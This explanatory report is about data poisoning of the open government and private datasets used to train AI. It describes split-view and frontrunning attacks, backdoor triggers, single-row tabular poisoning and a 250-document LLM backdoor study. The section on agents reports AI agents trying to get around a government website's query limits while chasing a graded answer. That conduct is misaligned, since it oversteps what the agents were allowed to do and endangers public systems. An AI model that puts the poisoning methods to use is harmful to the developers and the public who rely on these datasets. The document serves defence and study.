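# Protecting public and private datasets used to train AI from deliberate corruption

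## Open government data and its use in AI training

Open government data is data that a public body publishes for anyone to use, copy and redistribute, such as weather records, the text of laws and economic statistics. Researchers and businesses have long reused such data. Some AI developers now train models on it, and others build systems that look it up while answering a question. Someone who alters the data, or a copy of it, may therefore change what those systems learn or report. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate alteration, addition or removal of training records to change what a model learns. A poisoner may want to make the model less accurate in general or to give it a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal.

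Private data faces the same danger. A hospital may train a diagnostic model on its own patients' scans, and a false record among them does harm whether or not the scans are public. Here, a *publisher* releases a dataset and is responsible for its content, a *private holder* keeps a dataset for its own use or shares it under contract, and a *developer* trains or fine-tunes an AI model on the data. One organisation can fill more than one role, as some weather agencies do.

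### What makes the data open

ERA5 is a public *reanalysis* dataset, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, makes it for the European Commission by blending observations with short forecasts, and released it in 2019. Legislation.gov.uk is the official collection of UK statutes. According to The National Archives' *Legislation.gov.uk data reuse documentation*, anyone may reuse all of its text. The UK's Office for National Statistics publishes tables of economic figures.

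In the United States, the OPEN Government Data Act of 2019 makes federal data open by default. The US Congress' *115th Congress Public Law 435*, which contains the Act, requires agencies to release their public data in a machine-readable, open format under an open licence. The Act defines an open licence as a legal guarantee that the data is free of charge to the public and carries no restrictions on copying, publishing, distributing, transmitting, citing or adapting it. Much federal data needs no licence because, as the government's guidance page *Open Licenses* explains, anything that federal employees write or compile as part of their job automatically enters the public domain in the US.

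Agencies waited six years for full instructions, which came in the Office of Management and Budget's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025). The public entry point is the website Data.gov. The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) describes it as a directory that automatically gathers descriptions of datasets from agencies and sends users to the agencies' own sites for the data. So Data.gov does not usually hold a second copy to compare with a suspicious file.

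British public bodies mostly use a standard licence, The National Archives' *Open Government Licence for public sector information*. It lets anyone in the world copy, adapt and sell the data, free of charge and for ever. Users must acknowledge the source and may not suggest that their product has official status. The publisher provides the data "as is", with no warranty, no liability for errors and no promise to keep supplying it.

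These terms matter for safety because they make altered copies normal and lawful. The licence allows a company to convert the units in a government table, drop some columns and republish the result, and does not require it to mark the changes. The US criteria for open licences do allow a publisher to require that a modified version carry a different name or version number. The US Act's references to security cover disclosure, such as the risk that two harmless datasets reveal something sensitive when combined, but not corruption of the data.

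### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

An AI system can take in a dataset in three ways. In *training*, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on ERA5 records from 1979 to 2017. GraphCast receives the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and ERA5. *Fine-tuning* continues training an already trained model on further data. In *retrieval*, the system looks up information while it answers, as a chatbot does when it searches the web, and the weights don't change.

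When a publisher corrects a mistake, a system that retrieves the corrected page can give the right answer at its next lookup. But a model trained on the old version keeps what it learned until its developer retrains it, and other organisations that fine-tune that model can end up with the same error in their own models.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency, built a forecasting system from GraphCast, a private company's model trained on Europe's public weather record. NOAA fine-tuned GraphCast on its own data and ECMWF's, and its *Change Log* records that the resulting system, AIGFS, went into service in December 2025. NOAA writes that the weights of the GraphCast versions in a related project are "effectively trained on" ERA5 and later American and European analyses.

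### How much AI depends on official data

AI weather forecasting depends almost entirely on open government data. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that most AI weather models are trained on ECMWF's ERA5 dataset. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten of them, including GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's own system, AIFS. All ten use ERA5 as their main training data, and for seven it is the only dataset listed. ECMWF encourages this use. *Introducing the Anemoi training-ready version of ERA5* (Chantry, Buontempo and Raoult, 2025) announced a free edition that developers can use without preparing the data themselves. It has a coarser grid than the original but still takes up about half a terabyte, in more than 65,000 files.

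General chatbots are harder to assess because their developers train them on enormous collections of web text, of which any one dataset is a tiny part. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, is a major source of this text. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, found that as of April 2024 the archive had taken in 13,556 pages from data.gov.uk, the UK's catalogue of open data. Yet chatbot models correctly cited data.gov.uk statistics in response to only five of the ODI's 195 test queries.

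That result is now dated, and it is narrow, because a model might have learned an official figure from a newspaper that quoted it, which the count would miss. It still suggests that the datasets on data.gov.uk contributed little directly to what chatbots said in 2024. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports another trial, in which most of the chatbots failed on a single question about Britain's gross domestic product in 1973. That trial is weak evidence for the same conclusion, since it rests on one question about a year before the web existed.

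The ODI's work in 2026 concerned AI agents, which search for and analyse data themselves. It built a prototype of the National Data Library, a planned UK collection of public data. The UK government commits over £100 million to the library in *National Data Library* (2026). Horton (2026), in *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI*, says the prototype contains more than 100,000 datasets. Simperl, the ODI's research director, describes these as files in *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, and says they come from six public sources and total 38 gigabytes. In one demonstration, an agent combined official data on electric-vehicle chargers with parliamentary debates and produced a short report in under a minute.

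Other tests went worse. A search for crime statistics returned local releases that could not be added together, and one important Home Office dataset had not changed since 2018. When agents found data like this, they used news articles and commercial databases instead. The Open Data Institute's *Prototyping an AI-ready National Data Library* concludes that the government must make its own sources easier for agents to use. Guidelines from the US Department of Commerce and the UK government on "AI-ready" data have a similar aim. If these efforts succeed, more AI systems will draw directly on official datasets, and corruption in those datasets will affect more of them than it does today.

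Government web pages already matter more to chatbots than government datasets do. Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026), in *RADAR*, cite Pew Research Center figures for the United States showing that government sites make up 6% of the sources in AI-written search summaries, compared with 2% in ordinary search results. They also asked four chatbot models about 20 public services in each of 166 countries. The models tended to describe a country's services better when more web text existed in its main administrative language, which suggests that the overall amount of training text still matters a great deal. The Open Data Institute has since tested 11 models on more than 22,000 questions that it generated from the government website gov.uk, and found that their reliability varied widely.

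Exposure to false government data differs by type of AI system. A false value in a weather archive goes straight into the training of specialised models, whereas one in a spreadsheet on data.gov.uk may never reach a chatbot, or may reach it only after a journalist has repeated it.

### Unaltered data and true data

Two properties of a dataset are easy to confuse. *Integrity* means that nobody has changed the data without authority since a stated moment, such as its release. *Veracity* means that the data is true to what it describes. A dataset can have either one without the other:

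| | True to what it describes | Untrue |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has altered it since release** | A correct temperature, downloaded as published | A faulty temperature, downloaded as published |
| **Someone has altered it without authority** | A stranger corrects a mistyped figure in a shared copy | A stranger replaces a correct figure with a false one |

ERA5 itself provides an example for the top right-hand box. While studying GraphCast's mistakes, Christensen, Barker and colleagues (2026) noticed an odd one over the Ethiopian Highlands (*Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast*). At 06:00 UTC on about 7% of days in 2014–16, the model's forecast was up to five degrees colder than ERA5. They found no weather event that could explain the difference. ECMWF's own short forecasts agreed with GraphCast, and the error turned out to be in ERA5.

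An error in ECMWF's temperature estimates for Ethiopia arose without any malice. To estimate temperatures near the ground, ECMWF combines a short forecast with reports from weather stations, and discards any report that differs from the forecast by more than 7.5°C. A cluster of Ethiopian stations reports at non-standard hours, so the procedure was comparing temperatures from different times of day. The difference was usually large enough for the check to reject the reports, but on some days they were accepted. Because only 20 to 30 reports cover an area of roughly 700 by 700 kilometres, a few of them could raise the estimated temperature of the whole region. The error affected 8% of the 06:00 records in 1980 and 0.5% in 2000.

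All of those files could have reached users exactly as ECMWF released them, which limits what the standard technical safeguards can do. A *cryptographic hash* is a short value that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. A *digital signature* is a value made with a secret key that lets anyone check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. Both protect a file's integrity, but neither would have caught the warm mornings in Ethiopia.

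*Provenance*, the record of where data came from, who held it and what they did to it, is more useful for checking whether data is true, because it shows users whom to ask. For example, some texts on Legislation.gov.uk came from Westlaw, a commercial legal publisher, and each of these is labelled as such in its metadata.

### Why reuse in AI raises the stakes

AI adds to the long-standing risk of mistakes with official figures, partly because developers tend to treat official data as the truth against which they measure everything else. For example, *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, requires participants to train the AI part of their models only on the ERA5 dataset, and scores the results against ERA5 as well. It openly acknowledges that observations only weakly constrain some ERA5 variables, including surface rainfall. But this kind of scoring gives a model credit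 for reproducing an error it has learned, and can penalise better forecasts, as happened with GraphCast over Ethiopia.

Jordan and colleagues could not check the true answer for every service in 166 countries, so they scored whether a chatbot's answer rested on official sources. This was reasonable given the scale, but a chatbot that faithfully repeated a corrupted government page could score well. Few readers would catch the problem, since Pew found that people clicked a source inside an AI summary on only 1% of visits.

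A publisher cannot correct copies of a dataset that developers have already downloaded. ERA5 has a known bias in its upper-air temperatures for 2000 to 2006. ECMWF issued a corrected version of those years, ERA5.1, but the standard ERA5 still contains the bias. Developers have to learn of the correction and substitute the corrected data themselves. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which presents a system for forecasting several weeks ahead, made this substitution for the upper levels of the atmosphere.

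Even after faulty data is replaced, the dataset can remain inconsistent. *Efficient Generative AI Boosts Probabilistic Forecasting of Sudden Stratospheric Warmings* (2025) reports an experiment in which replacing the faulty years with ERA5.1 changed the model's forecasts. The researchers warned that the join between corrected and uncorrected years might mislead a model and cancel some of the benefit of the correction.

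Because ten weather models learn from one archive, a single error in it can also affect many of them. Comparing the models may not reveal the error, since they could all have learned it. But Christensen and colleagues found that GraphCast had largely ignored the false warm mornings, with only a small, steady loss of accuracy over the region. This is mildly reassuring about occasional errors that make no physical sense, but less so about deliberate ones, which an attacker could design to look plausible.

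Finally, a trained model does not show which record caused a bad forecast, because training spreads each record's influence across a vast number of weights. The researchers found the Ethiopian error because they had both the forecasts and the training data, and could see that the two disagreed. Someone with only the finished model could not have made that comparison.

### Whether closed data is safer

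The Ethiopian case is a good argument against governments publishing less data. The team that found the error included researchers at the University of Oxford and staff of ECMWF, and it needed both the archive and a model that another organisation had trained on it. If the archive had been closed, outsiders could not have begun. Christensen and colleagues also say that the availability of ERA5, including its licence, arguably made the rapid progress of AI forecasting possible.

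US law also gives outsiders ways to complain about errors in government data. The OPEN Government Data Act requires each agency to name a contact who responds to data quality problems. Guidelines issued under an older law, the Information Quality Act of 2000, let affected people ask an agency to correct information it has published. A company's private training set usually has no equivalent process. Errors that the company's staff miss may go unnoticed, since a patient whose scan a model misreads cannot inspect the training data.

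Relying on the public to find every error would be a mistake. ERA5 is very closely studied, and the paper describing it receives around 4,000 citations a year. Yet the Ethiopian error stayed in the public archive for more than six years before Christensen and colleagues described it, and they found it while looking for something else. A little-used table on a government website will have far fewer readers. Those readers may also struggle to tell a correction from tampering, because it is still an open question how agencies should document changes to the data behind Data.gov, according to the Congressional Research Service.

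Private holders have the advantage that they can limit who receives a copy, and an attacker who cannot read a dataset will find it harder to craft false records that fit in. But keeping a dataset secret does not stop false records from entering it. Nor does an open licence let people change the publisher's original, only their own copies. The faulty Ethiopian temperatures entered ERA5 before it was published, and they would have entered a secret archive the same way. Closing the data would mainly reduce the number of altered copies in circulation. A publisher can make those copies detectable by signing the original, while keeping the data open to people who might find its mistakes.

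## Where a dataset can be corrupted between collection and training

A dataset passes through several organisations before a developer trains a model on it, and people at each of them can change it. For example, an imaginary city publishes a monthly table of road collisions, with the date, place and severity of each crash. Police officers report the crashes, and the city's transport department stores the reports in a database and exports a file to the city's public data portal. Other organisations copy the file, and a developer downloads one of the copies to train a model that predicts which junctions are dangerous.

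### A threat map for one table

| Where the data is | Who could change it | What they need | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | A police officer, or a driver who reports a crash online | Permission to submit a report | Someone who compares the reports with hospital or insurance records |
| The city's database | Staff, contractors or an intruder | An account that can edit records | Colleagues, if the database logs every edit |
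| The public portal | Portal staff, the company that hosts the portal, or an intruder | Control of the portal, or of an account that uploads files | Users who kept last month's file |
| Third-party copies | Anyone | Somewhere to post a copy | Someone who compares the copy with the city's file |
| The developer's store | The developer's staff, contractors or an intruder | Access to the training files | The developer's engineers, if they recorded what they downloaded |

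An officer can file a false report at the roadside without breaking into any system, and every later copy of the data will include it. But officers can falsify only their own reports, while someone who can edit the database can change any row, including those from years ago. Both kinds of change reach everyone who uses the table. A change to the developer's stored copy affects only that developer's models and any models built from them, but nobody outside the company can see it.

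Third-party copies are the easiest to alter because the licence lets anyone edit and republish the table. The hard part for an attacker is getting a developer, or an AI research agent looking for data, to choose the altered copy over the city's own. The publisher may also change its own file on the portal without telling anyone, as happened with some US health datasets in 2025.

Official guidance uses broader stages. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, divides the life of an AI system into six stages, from planning to monitoring. It lists risks from the data supply chain at all six, and malicious changes to data at every stage after planning. The agencies warn about data that third parties collect or curate, and about data that an organisation fails to protect after taking it in. They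 wrote mainly for organisations that use AI. Their second stage, "Collect & Process Data", covers everything from the roadside to the developer's download, so a city that wants to know where its own table is exposed has to divide that stage further.

Some of the answers change for a private dataset, such as a table of collisions that an insurer compiles from its customers' claims. Customers have money at stake when they report a collision, so the insurer should expect more false reports than the police do, but it also has a strong reason to investigate them. Its internal database faces the same threats as the city's. It has no public portal, and outside copies exist only where it has shared the data under contract, so it can list who has a copy and ask them to compare files.

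A private holder can be worse off at the last step. If the insurer trains its own model, one employee may be able to edit both the original records and the training files, and nobody outside the company will have an older copy that exposes the change.

### Datasets that list web addresses

Datasets assembled from websites that other people control give outsiders a way to insert false records. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker could do this, and measured the resulting damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider with little money or skill could get the records in at all, and describes two ways of doing it.

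The first, *split-view poisoning*, affects datasets that contain web addresses instead of the material itself. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion image addresses with captions. Its makers did not distribute the images, which would have taken up several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright all discourage makers of such datasets from distributing the material. Each developer who uses the list therefore has to download the images, perhaps years after the makers collected them. If the image at an address changes in the meantime, the developer trains on a different image from the one the makers collected.

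When an image dataset is distributed as a list of web addresses and captions, an attacker can corrupt it by buying an expired domain on the list. Once a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can take it over and serve different images from the old addresses. The new owner cannot alter the captions, add addresses to the list, or change images that developers have already downloaded, but everyone who downloads the images later will receive the replacements.

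Carlini and colleagues checked ten image datasets for domains that had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M for about $60. Earlier experiments had poisoned models with a share of that size. COYO-700M was vulnerable even on the day of its release. It had taken nearly a year to compile, and 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

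An attacker gains little from corrupting an old list unless people still download its images. To check whether they do, the researchers bought some of the expired domains for each dataset and recorded the requests that arrived, answering every image request with an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

### Datasets built from snapshots

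A *snapshot* is a copy of a changing dataset as it stood at one moment. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of the whole encyclopedia and asks developers to use these instead of crawling its live pages. Anyone can edit an article, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. In the second attack, *frontrunning*, an attacker makes a false edit just before the snapshot process copies the article. The snapshot then keeps the false version permanently, even though volunteers soon correct the live page.

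Frontrunning works only if the attacker knows roughly when an article will be copied. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia copied articles into its snapshot in a predictable order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could usually estimate when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour. They also found that about a third of corrections over 18 months of edits took more than an hour. From these findings, they estimated that false edits could have entered the snapshot in up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

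The researchers calculated that figure without making any edits themselves. It assumes one attempt per article and no other defences. They thought a real attacker would be unlikely to reach it because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks offenders, although someone interested in only a few articles could keep trying. Of the 35 Wikipedias in other languages that they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English edition, and the worst had an estimated rate of 25.3%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict.

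### What has changed since 2023

Six of the image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash for each image. A developer can hash each downloaded image and discard those that don't match. Carlini and colleagues also added this as an optional check to img2dataset, which made most of the download requests they had recorded.

LAION, the German non-profit behind several of these datasets, calculated its hashes in March 2023 in response to the study. It withdrew LAION-5B that December, after a Stanford researcher found that the list included links to suspected child abuse images. The replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has 5.5 billion entries (LAION, 2024). LAION compared the hashes with lists from child protection organisations to identify and remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them. Developers can also check the hashes of the images they download to exclude any that someone has substituted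 since early 2023.

Hashes protect only developers who check them, and checking them can mean discarding much of a dataset. Hashes were already available for two older collections of face photographs, but nearly all the download programs ignored them. Carlini and colleagues also tested the check on CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million images released in 2018. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had a matching hash. Even harmless changes, such as resizing an image, alter its hash. A developer who enforced the check would therefore lose two thirds of the dataset, which is a strong incentive to switch it off. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared had no cryptographic hashes.

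For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, so that an attacker would no longer know when to edit them. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism. If the copying were spread evenly over 24 hours, a false edit would have to remain in place much longer to be sure of inclusion, and about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles would be protected. Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Allowing a day for this instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism corrected from 50% to 90%. Neither method would help much with a false edit that no editor noticed. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the study came out, but it is unclear whether the snapshot process has changed since.

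### Which government datasets share these weaknesses

The study did not cover government data, but its distinction between lists and snapshots is useful there too. Data.gov mostly points to files on agencies' own websites, much as LAION's list points to images, so what a developer downloads today may differ from what somebody reviewed last year. Buying an expired domain is a much smaller threat, however, because only government bodies can register names ending in .gov. The danger is greater when an official catalogue points to a site run by a contractor or a university, whose domain anyone may be able to buy if it lapses.

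The city's collision table can produce a split view without an attacker. Each month the city posts a new file at the same address, and it revises old rows when, for example, an injured person later dies. A developer who follows a saved link will get a different table from the one a colleague checked in the spring. The hash will not match, just as it would not after tampering. The developer can tell an official update from tampering only if the city explains the change. A developer who uses the colleague's copy avoids this problem but misses the corrections.

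Frontrunning requires a dataset that strangers can write to. The public cannot edit the ERA5 weather archive or the UK's official economic statistics, so neither can be frontrun. Nor can the collision table if all its rows come from the police. But if the city lets drivers file reports online and exports them on a fixed date before anyone has checked them, someone could submit false ones the night before. Tables of consumer complaints or residents' reports of potholes could have the same weakness. A publisher can remove most of this weakness by leaving time for review between the last accepted report and the export.

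Government web pages also reach developers through the Common Crawl archive. Strangers cannot normally edit a government page, but they can publish a false copy elsewhere, and the archive may collect both. Carlini and colleagues consider such archives harder to defend than Wikipedia, because there is no trusted original to compare them with and no editors to catch malicious changes.

### States

Military writers openly discuss corrupting an opponent's data. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes Chinese plans for what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls counter-AI warfare. An article in the PLA's newspaper divided the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommended attacking all three at once. Attacks on data include feeding junk to an opponent's systems and inserting corrupted examples. A 2024 study by PLA researchers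 also lists planting backdoors.

The operations that Defense One describes in practice are more conventional than tampering with training data. In one exercise, a commander set out decoy guns that fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. The other side attacked the decoys and revealed its own positions. The decoys deceived a finished system on the battlefield and didn't alter the data it was trained on, so the exercise is weak evidence that the same army is tampering with public datasets.

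Public data could still become a military target. *China's Military AI Wish List*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analyses requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army. Some are for AI that uses openly available data to support strategic decisions. An army that relies on such data gives its opponents a motive to corrupt it. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes corrupting data a possible military strategy, which could have profound implications for civilian uses of data.

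Militaries other than China's might also be interested in poisoning data. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, treats covertly poisoning adversaries' AI as an option for the United States, and says the country must also prepare for adversaries to do the same to it. One of its examples is a system that misreads a battlefield because it learned from contaminated terrain data. Governments commonly publish maps and elevation data.

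Civilians may rely on the same data as armed forces. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* compares poisoning such a dataset with contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel, which is easier to classify in law because it has few consequences for civilians and its effects appear soon. Data poisoning can have greater consequences for civilians, and its effects can take longer to appear. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, adds that poisoned data can affect people who never see the altered source, unlike propaganda, which depends on people seeing it. For example, altered collision records could lead an app to recommend a dangerous route to a cyclist who never sees those records.

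All this establishes motive and preparation. None of these publications identifies a public dataset that a state has poisoned.

### Insiders

An employee or contractor may already have the access that an outsider would need to steal. NSA and its partner agencies tell organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they receive it. Someone in the city's transport department could change the recorded locations of a few crashes so that they no longer appear at a junction whose design that person had approved. A data engineer could make the same change in the developer's copy, where fewer people could object.

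The defences against split-view poisoning do not address corruption by insiders. Carlini and colleagues state that they assume the people who maintain, compile and download datasets are honest. If a dishonest maintainer falsifies the collision table and then calculates its hash, every user's check will succeed. The agencies' warning is sensible on general grounds, but they give no documented example of an insider corrupting a government dataset to influence AI.

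### Commercial interests

A company might corrupt a dataset to make its product look better or a rival look worse. A property firm, for example, might benefit if a model rated the roads around its new estate as safe. The best available evidence of commercial manipulation concerns retrieval, not training data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined 9,676 pages in Common Crawl that contained prompt injections, text written as instructions to any AI system that reads the page. Sites for job listings, shopping, web hosting and phone services had elevated rates of these injections, even among fairly popular domains. The researchers suggest that sites with an economic motive, or that provide infrastructure, are disproportionately affected.

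These instructions also tend to stay in place. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65% already had an injection then. Most of the web has no volunteer editors checking for false statements, so one planted on an ordinary site can stay up until the next crawl without careful timing. The injections are evidence that people plant text for AI to find, but not that companies alter official statistics.

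### Online groups that oppose AI

The clearest evidence of deliberate poisoning comes from people who object to AI companies collecting their work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 931,640 posts written in 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026, and identified 3,312 actions against AI that people discussed or said they had taken. In the communities devoted to arguments over AI, only 4.6% of these actions involved data poisoning. It was more common to alter images so that models learn the wrong thing from them or cannot copy an artist's style.

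Zhang and colleagues then followed the output of three online tools. Two were *tarpits*, which generate an endless series of pages to trap the programs that collect web pages. The third, Poison Fountain, sends these programs text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors. The researchers found defects such as broken logic or invented facts in 66.5% of its code samples. Even so, 93.6% of the samples passed a public filtering procedure that developers use to clean code for training, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code. The filters examine format and do not check whether the code is correct.

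Some of this material has reached public datasets. Common Crawl contained 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. One tarpit page was also in FineWeb, a published dataset that developers use to train language models. These amounts are small for collections of this size, and they do not establish that any model behaves differently as a result.

These groups are unlikely to threaten the city's collision table. They mostly protest by changing what their own websites or pictures give to AI companies, which requires no access to anyone else's records. But the success of Poison Fountain's code suggests that a developer's general-purpose filter may not catch a false table, since a falsified collision record can have a valid date, a real street name and a plausible severity.

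### AI agents that tried to break in

In 2026, AI agents also reached the portal stage from outside, with no apparent intent to corrupt data. OpenAI disclosed on September 25 that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026), the agents had accessed public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, and the Census Bureau. OpenAI said it had found no changes to the SEC's data or systems.

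Transluce, a research lab that investigates AI systems, reported an attempted break-in at a US Department of Education site that publishes school statistics (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*). On June 17, agents that appear to have come from OpenAI sent the site more than 200,000 requests, including one crude, unsuccessful attempt to get around its normal limits on queries. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

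The statistics the agents were looking for were already public. Cable and colleagues matched the requests to a question about school counsellors and harassment in four states, which came from a test of web research. They infer that the agents were trying to answer a question on which they were being graded, and that nobody had told them to hack anything. In May and June, agents also made unsuccessful attempts against Library and Archives Canada while seeking divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers do not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI. They did not find that the agents had obtained non-public information in either case.

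The agents wanted to read the records and changed nothing, so this was not data poisoning. But a flaw that lets an intruder read a database can sometimes let the intruder change it too. The agents attacked a site whose contents are free, apparently because it was keeping them from getting an answer. Publishers of free data might not expect such attacks.

### Whether anyone has poisoned government data to corrupt AI

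None of the studies, news reports or official guidance described above documents a confirmed case of someone poisoning an open government dataset to corrupt AI. The confirmed cases involve other material, such as the Poison Fountain and tarpit pages in Common Crawl. The known incidents on government websites involve agents that did not change the data.

This is only modestly reassuring, since none of these works involved searching government datasets for poisoning. Carlini and colleagues came closest to a systematic search, but they studied image datasets. They checked CC3M and LAION-400M for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in CC3M, whose new owner was only showing advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

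The LAION-400M search also shows that an attack could hide among many harmless changes. Within about nine months of the dataset's release, some 183 million of its roughly 400 million images had changed at least slightly. The researchers could inspect only a sample of a few thousand domains, and found nothing that appeared malicious. A false record is similarly hard to spot in a government table that changes every month, unless the publisher says which rows it changed and why.

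## How much corrupted data it takes to change a model

How much protection a dataset needs depends partly on how much of it an attacker would have to corrupt. In some experiments, a single false row changed a prediction. But false temperatures that appeared over Ethiopia on about 7% of mornings had little effect on GraphCast. The difference comes partly from what the attacker wants and partly from how much clean data contradicts the false records.

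### Three aims of poisoning

*Indiscriminate* poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. *Targeted* poisoning causes errors in one or a few chosen cases without changing the model's other answers. A backdoor also leaves answers to ordinary inputs unchanged, but it works on any input that contains the attacker's chosen signal, including inputs the attacker has never seen.

Indiscriminate poisoning of the imaginary city's collision table would make a model worse at predicting crashes everywhere. Targeted poisoning would make the model rate one dangerous junction as safe. A backdoor would make it rate any junction as safe if the junction's record contained a trigger, such as a particular misspelt street name.

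General damage is the easiest to notice because developers routinely test a model on records held back from training. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, call it sabotage and consider it relatively easy to detect for this reason. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) supports them with experiments on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Swapping labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, but on the clothing images they lowered accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points, a loss that occurred when a fifth of the images were poisoned. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily have approved those models.

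### Averages

The effect of false records is easiest to calculate for an average. Suppose the city also publishes 10,000 hourly traffic counts with a mean of 50 vehicles, and someone changes a randomly chosen share *e* of them to a value *v*. If the original mean is *m*, the untouched counts contribute (1 − *e*)*m* to the new mean and the false ones contribute *ev*. The mean therefore moves by *e*(*v* − *m*). Changing 1% of the counts to 500 moves it by 0.01 × (500 − 50) = 4.5 vehicles, or 9%.

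| Share of counts changed | False value | Movement of the mean | As a percentage of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 4.5 | 9% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 49.5 | 99% |
| 10% | 95 | 4.5 | 9% |

An attacker who falsifies fewer records can do the same damage by making each one more extreme. A single count of 45,050 would also move the mean by 4.5. The attacker can instead change many records slightly. Setting a tenth of the counts to 95 moves the mean as far as setting a hundredth of them to 500, and a count of 95 doesn't look odd.

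A *trimmed mean* limits the damage from extreme values. The city sorts the counts, discards the lowest 1% and the highest 1%, and averages the rest. Suppose the genuine counts range evenly from 0 to 100. If someone changes 1% of them to 500, trimming removes every false value, along with the 100 lowest genuine ones, and the result is about 50.5 instead of 54.5. The protection weakens quickly once there are more false values than trimming discards from the top. If 2% of the counts are changed to 500, half of the false values remain and the trimmed mean is about 55. Trimming also doesn't help if a tenth of the counts are changed to 95, because 95 is well inside the genuine range.

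Trimming also causes errors when extreme values are real. Suppose nobody has tampered with the table, but 1% of the counts come from a ring road that carries 500 vehicles an hour. The other counts average about 45.5, so the true mean is 50. The trimmed mean leaves out the ring road and comes to about 46, an error of 8%, which is nearly as large as the 9% error that trimming would have prevented. The same problem affects records of floods, heatwaves and fatal crashes, which are often kept because of the rare values.

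### Predictions from tables

One corrupted row can affect a model that predicts from a table much more than it would affect an average, or much less. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested the effect of adding one row that describes the targeted case but gives it the wrong label. The row reversed 98.7% of the targeted predictions in a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reversed 52% in CatBoost, which builds trees one after another, and 1.8% in a logistic regression. When the added row had the correct label, none of these predictions changed.

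The way these models work probably explains much of the gap. A logistic regression fits each column's weight to all the rows, so one row among many barely changes it. A decision tree keeps dividing the rows into smaller groups, and in a small enough group one false row can determine the prediction. The percentages may not be typical, because the researchers chose their datasets for how well a different type of model performed on them.

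The other type, the tabular foundation model, is already trained on other tables. It reads a new table when it makes a prediction, so a false row takes effect without any training. With three or more false rows, the two models tested got almost every targeted prediction wrong, while a standard measure of performance on the other rows changed by at most 0.001 on average. Of the few targets still predicted correctly with five false rows, most had a genuine duplicate in the table with the correct label.

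For the city, this means the 1% in the traffic example is a poor guide to safety. Someone who wants one junction to look safe might need to corrupt only a handful of rows. Several independent records of the same junction would make that harder.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker would need to corrupt a fixed percentage of a language model's training text, such as 0.1%. In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested that assumption. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes their experiments, the largest of this kind up to that time.

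The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion *parameters*, or weights. Each model received about 20 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio of training text to model size. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents linked a trigger phrase to meaningless text, so that a poisoned model would write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

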